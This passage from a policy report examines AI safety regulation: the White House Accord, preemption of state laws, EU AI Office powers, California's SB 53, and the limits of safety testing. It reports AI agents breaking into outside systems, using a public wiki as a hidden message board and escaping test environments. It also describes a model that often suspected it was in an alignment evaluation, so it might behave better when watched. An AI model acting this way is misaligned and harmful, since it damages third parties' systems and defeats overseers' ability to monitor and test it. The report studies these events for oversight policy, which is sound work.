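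| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. The first board review is due by the same date as the standards, so the directors may have little to review except plans. They could still ask useful questions, such as whether the safety team can stop an experiment without a senior executive's permission.

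The deadlines make the Accord easier to check. By January journalists can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and which one. A refusal to answer would also be informative. Checking the quality of the audits will be much harder, since the agreed deadlines don't require anyone to publish one.

### Whether the Accord is enough

The administration's case for the Accord is that the companies know their models best and can act immediately. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Speaker Mike Johnson praised the planned layers of internal and external review. The companies started carrying out the commitments within about three months, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose models took years to arrive.

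A voluntary system can also prepare for a binding one. If six large companies hire auditors, those auditors gain experience and legislators can later see which checks were useful. Deutscher notes that the start-up AIUC has already published a standard for AI safety audits, with input from AI companies and executives at large businesses. The Accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

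It is less clear how much the new promises add. The companies already followed several of the practices when they signed, according to Deutscher, and the existing controls had failed to stop the Hugging Face break-in. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI's problem was more that the people raising concerns lacked power than that there were too few of them. The Accord's internal teams will make a difference only if executives listen to them, whether by choice or because the board requires it.

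Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of shareholder value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly countered this the same day when he said the company would delay its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

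Another problem with the Accord is that the main reports go to the company's own board. The coalition's September letter concerned the August framework, but its reasoning about public oversight applies here too. A hospital deciding whether to use Alder-1 would learn that Alder had an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor found.

OpenAI has called for mandatory rules, but its position has varied. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The company can support compulsory tests and oppose licensing without contradiction, but its general support for regulation gives little indication of which bill it would accept.

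A developer can have good reasons to want the law to require it to test its models. If one company spends six weeks on tests and a rival spends an afternoon, the rival reaches customers first. A legal minimum would reduce that advantage. Large companies can also pay for compliance more easily than small ones, and they may hope that a federal law will free them from state rules. So OpenAI's request for mandatory testing suggests that it is feasible, but Congress would still have to judge each proposal on its details.

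### The campaign to override state laws

The Trump administration has put more effort into preempting state AI laws than into creating a federal testing rule. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directed against state AI laws.

The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was asked to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. The commission regulates communications, and its legal authority to set such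 a standard is doubtful.

An executive order can't repeal SB 53. To defeat a state law, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It is hard to argue that a state testing rule conflicts with federal law when there is no federal testing rule. The threat of losing federal money may still discourage legislators in states that depend on it. The threat didn't stop New York from signing its final RAISE Act in March 2026 or Illinois from passing its audit law in July.

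The order also asked the president's advisers to draft legislation. The resulting White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Having no new bodies would rule out Warner's safety board, though not necessarily a larger role for CAISI.

The Great American AI Act would give companies a temporary break from state laws on model development in exchange for federal duties. State attorneys general could enforce the new standards, and states could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office says the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft turns a minimum standard into a maximum. If a new danger appeared in the second year, a state couldn't tighten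 its rules on development in response, even if Congress did nothing.

That is a serious drawback, but the three-year limit reduces it. Whether it is worth accepting depends on what Congress requires in return. A national law requiring competent outside testing would probably protect people better than three state laws that let developers choose their own tests. The June draft would mainly require published frameworks, which those states already require, so it would trade the states' freedom to go further for larger fines and national coverage.

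### What the midterm elections change

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters chose the Congress that meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs and largely decides which bills get a vote. Before the election, Roll Call noted that a Democratic majority in the Senate could make Cantwell chair of the Commerce Committee again, which would give her framework a much better chance of becoming a bill.

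Trump remains president until January 2029 regardless of the elections, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, more than either party has. A testing mandate therefore needs support from both parties, and either Trump's acquiescence or enough votes to override him. Preemption is the most obvious concession Democrats could offer in return, and the version that 99 senators voted against in 2025 included no federal safety duties.

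## What voluntary promises and binding rules have delivered

By the end of 2024, companies could show that they had done about half of what they had promised the White House. The binding rules have a much shorter record, because the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies, but no fine or withdrawn model had been reported. Regulators have clearly learned more about the developers, but it is much harder to tell whether any model is safer as a result, partly because models now often show signs of recognising that they are being tested.

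### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues measured how well companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company has outside experts red-team its models. They scored 16 companies on these, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the criterion. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

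The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13. Some promises did far better than others:

| What the companies promised | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI-made audio and images | 92% | Includes companies that make neither |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
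| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with governments (one criterion) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored |

The first figure overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and generally got the points anyway. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The lower figure must be right, because three companies met two of the three criteria, eleven met none, and the other two can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

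On testing, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered every type of risk in the commitments.

Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, so the companies may have kept more of their promises than the average of 53 per cent suggests. They had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. But a hospital choosing between Alder-1 and a rival model can't rely on precautions it can't check, so the score is a fair measure of what the promises gave outsiders.

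Later assessments are hardly more encouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, compiled by a group of academics, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from the addition of new questions and companies. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also from December 2025, gave none of its eight companies a grade above C+. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, and its index grades safety practice in general, including things the companies never promised.

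The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts published in February, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are probably the most visible result of the Seoul commitments, though publishing one is among the easier promises to keep.

### A safety report that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It published no safety report that day, although it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card, a short document on a model's tests and limits, when the model became generally available. The card appeared about three weeks later, when anyone with a free account could already use the model.

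In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. No one is responsible under the commitments for settling such disputes.

OpenAI gave a different explanation when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. It said the model was not a frontier model and so didn't need one.

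California's SB 53 has since made both explanations harder to use. A chatbot open to millions of people hardly fits the law's exception for models shared mainly for development or evaluation, whatever the company calls the release. The law also defines frontier models by training compute, so calling a model modest doesn't settle whether it is one.

### What the AI Office can do

Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

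| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
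| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a provider over its models, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that giving false, incomplete or misleading answers is also punishable in itself, as is refusing access to a model. Suppose Alder tells the AI Office that outside biologists spent six weeks on Alder-1 when they spent only one week. The Commission could fine Alder for that answer even if the model turned out to be harmless.

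According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores both.

Ordering a company to add safeguards takes longer. Under Article 93, the Commission can do so when an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before giving an order, it will usually hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer binding commitments. A recall would remove the model from the EU market, but Alder could still offer it in San Francisco.

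### Whether the AI Office can test a model before release

Article 92 allows evaluations of AI models to check a provider's compliance when its answers are insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board first. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't quite support that, because it has no condition on whether the model is already on sale.

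The AI Office's power to demand access arguably covers unreleased models. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, and Alder must notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold well before launch. If Alder then gave poor answers about its tests, the AI Office could try to demand access at once. Alder could reply that most of its duties begin when it puts the model on the market, and no court has decided the point.

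Even on the broader reading, Article 92 doesn't create routine inspections. Alder doesn't have to submit each new model, and an evaluation doesn't automatically suspend a launch. The AI Office would also have to send questions, read the replies, consult the Board and obtain access, and it may have only a few weeks between the end of training and release. At most, then, the press claim is right that the EU could check an advanced model before people can use it, but the EU doesn't do so as a matter of course.

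### Who received the first requests

News reports disagree about when the AI Office first used its powers and how many companies it contacted. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's date is consistent with Euractiv's report on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

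*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv gives the same figure for the questions about copyright alone, and adds that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Most likely, more than 30 companies received requests in total, most or all of them had to answer about copyright, and a smaller, undisclosed number had to answer about safety.

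The Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). These were apparently a later set. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had said in August that the first round left out some providers because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In mid-September the Commission still wouldn't say whether the two companies had received formal requests. By 12 October Virkkunen had said that both had received them, along with several unnamed Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

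The AI Office's safety questions in the August round went beyond test scores. It asked how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions are sensible because brief and extensive testing can produce similar-looking reports.

### The inquiries into escaped agents

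The October requests concerned the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. So the AI Office has already put its formal power to one practical use, getting information that cooperation hadn't produced.

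The Commission asked both companies for more in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc relayed this on 6 December.

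Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say the exemption covers testing. The Commission will probably answer that the duty to assess risks also applies during internal research, at least for companies that already sell models in the EU. If the exemption does cover testing, the most serious AI incidents of 2026 fall outside the strictest AI law in force, which would strengthen the case for amending it.

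The incidents also tested the duty to report. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Foo (2026) quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public. The officials were in a better position to know, and Benifei may not have heard about a confidential notice.

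The record on a third incident is less reassuring. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman wouldn't say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If OpenAI filed the incident report only in September, it would have trouble showing that it had acted "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. On 11 September outside researchers published details of another attack by OpenAI agents, this one in May on the software library RubyGems.

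That day the same spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had the power to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission issued no such order in the next three months.

### Thirty-six people and slow national governments

The unit that handles the most advanced models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure, 40, for everyone in the office who worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100. The office can also call on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how far people can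 still monitor models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

Thirty-six people can read the replies from 30 companies, but they can't also repeat each company's tests. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and several researchers pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including training compute figures and evaluation results. Building that capacity seems a better use of money than adding new duties, since the AI Office already has the legal right to most of the evidence.

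National governments have been slower. Each member state had to appoint its authorities by 2 August 2025 and tell the Commission which one would be its single contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. More have probably done so since, but just before enforcement began, the European Commission still warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that success would depend on member states appointing authorities and giving them enough resources.

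This matters more for chatbots than for models. The AI Office supervises Alder Chat, but national authorities have to supervise Emma, the shoe shop's support chatbot, and thousands of products like it. In a country without a working authority, a customer deceived by such a chatbot has a right to a notice but nobody to complain to. The AI Office in Brussels, with its few dozen safety specialists, can't do the missing authority's work.

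### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

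The case shows why rules that a company writes for itself are hard to enforce. Both sides relied on the same document, which the company had written, so the state would have had to prove that the company misunderstood its own words.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. SB 53 has no general duty to have adequate safeguards, so the state must base that claim on another law or on promises in OpenAI's framework. As of early December, less than three weeks after the suit was filed, no penalty under SB 53 had been reported.

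A law may lead to few fines because companies are obeying it, so a low number doesn't prove that the law is failing. In California, outsiders can barely tell whether companies are obeying the law, because the incident reports are confidential.

### What passing a test would prove

Suppose Congress or the EU required a fixed set of safety tests and Alder-1 passed them all. How reassuring that would be depends on the type of test. Some tests measure what a model can do, and in these a failed attempt at something dangerous is weaker evidence about ability than a successful one. If Alder-1 writes a working cyberattack, it has the ability. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, the testers may have tested it badly, or it may have held back.

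Alignment tests have a worse problem because the model may suspect it is being tested. Testers give a model an opportunity to misbehave, such as unsupervised access to somebody else's password, and observe what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects this may behave better than usual, so the test may reveal little about how it normally acts.

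Suppose Alder runs 1,000 independent scenarios and its model behaves well in all of them. If the scenarios were a fair sample of ordinary use, Alder could be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios and Alder can trust only the other 40, that upper limit rises more than twentyfold, to about 7 per cent. Even the 40 may not be safe to trust, since a model can presumably suspect a test without writing the thought down.

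This is a worst case, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently from one that doesn't. The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show that the model was pretending in any of those cases, and a company can't tell from the pass rate alone whether it was.

Outside evaluators can still learn a lot if they get more than chat access to the model. They can rewrite the scenarios to look more like real work and see whether the model's behaviour changes. With access to its internals, they can try to suppress the signs that it suspects a test, then run the test again. They can also read records of the model's unstaged work inside the company. None of this works if the developer offers only a week's access to the finished chatbot. That is why the AI Office's question about the terms of outside evaluation may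 be more useful than a demand for more test results.

Unlike tests, incident reports describe what happened when the consequences were real, and regulators can use them to check the tests. If Alder rated the risk of a model escaping its test environment as very low in May, and the model escaped in July, a regulator would know that Alder's method was unreliable and could ask what else it had missed. But a report depends on the company noticing the incident and admitting it. Outside researchers brought the RubyGems attack to public attention, about four months late.

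Required tests are therefore worth having, but a pass shouldn't end the inquiry. A pass shows only that the company looked for certain dangers with certain methods and didn't find them. A law that treated it as proof of safety would give companies a defence just as the tests were becoming less reliable.

### What the law changed and what companies already did

Many of the practices that the new laws require are older than the laws. The table compares four of them.

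| Practice | Before the duty | Since the duty | Probable effect of the law so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Leading developers already did it | Required for models with systemic risk | Small for the leaders, perhaps larger for others |
| Safety frameworks | Many developers had published one | Required in California | Harder to abandon or ignore |
| Summaries of training data | No general duty to publish | Many were sketchy or missing a year later | Small until enforcement began |
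| Marks on AI-written text | Not part of the White House promise | Part of Article 50(2) | Probably large |

Developers have had to publish training summaries for new models since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce this duty for the first year. Euractiv found that many developers had provided little information or none. In August 2026 the Commission wrote to those that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. Some of them may have had a legal excuse, because the deadline for older models is August 2027. Still, the first year suggests that a binding duty can work much like a voluntary promise when no one can enforce it.

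The evidence on marking, by contrast, suggests that the binding rule had an effect. Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable marks in most of the image generators they audited. Anthropic published details of its text watermark in the month when Article 50 began to apply. Watermarking text has an obvious cost for a company and little commercial benefit, so the timing is hard to explain without the law.

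The law can also influence companies before it applies. In the months before August 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission said it would make sure it had access to Mythos from August if needed. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from both companies. Officially the companies had offered access, but they also knew that the Commission would soon be able to require it and that cooperating early would look better.

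### Why the record is too short

A fair test of the rules would compare what companies did under them with what the same companies would have done without them, which nobody can observe. A before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the rules' effect, because too much else changed at the same time. The EU's powers began within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, which gave every developer a reason to improve its security regardless of the law. The White House Accord followed in September. If Alder hired ten more security engineers that autumn, it could attribute the hiring to the EU's powers, the attack or the Accord.

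Comparing companies that made promises with those that didn't has a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories of the White House commitments averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies 41 per cent. The researchers suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better, rather than that early commitment or membership made companies more careful. They also noted little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better, and four months of EU enforcement have added only a little.

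Serious incidents are also too rare for counts over such a period to be reliable. Suppose six became known in the four months before a rule took effect and three in the four months after. Even if the true average had stayed at six, chance alone would produce three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. A reporting duty makes the count even harder to interpret, because it can double the number of known incidents while the real number falls.

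More time will improve the statistics but won't reduce the secrecy around Model Reports and incident reports. Regulators could protect companies' secrets and still publish anonymous totals, such as how often an outside evaluator found a danger the company had missed, or how often a company delayed or changed a launch because of a test. Those figures would be better evidence than the number of frameworks and reports companies have filed.
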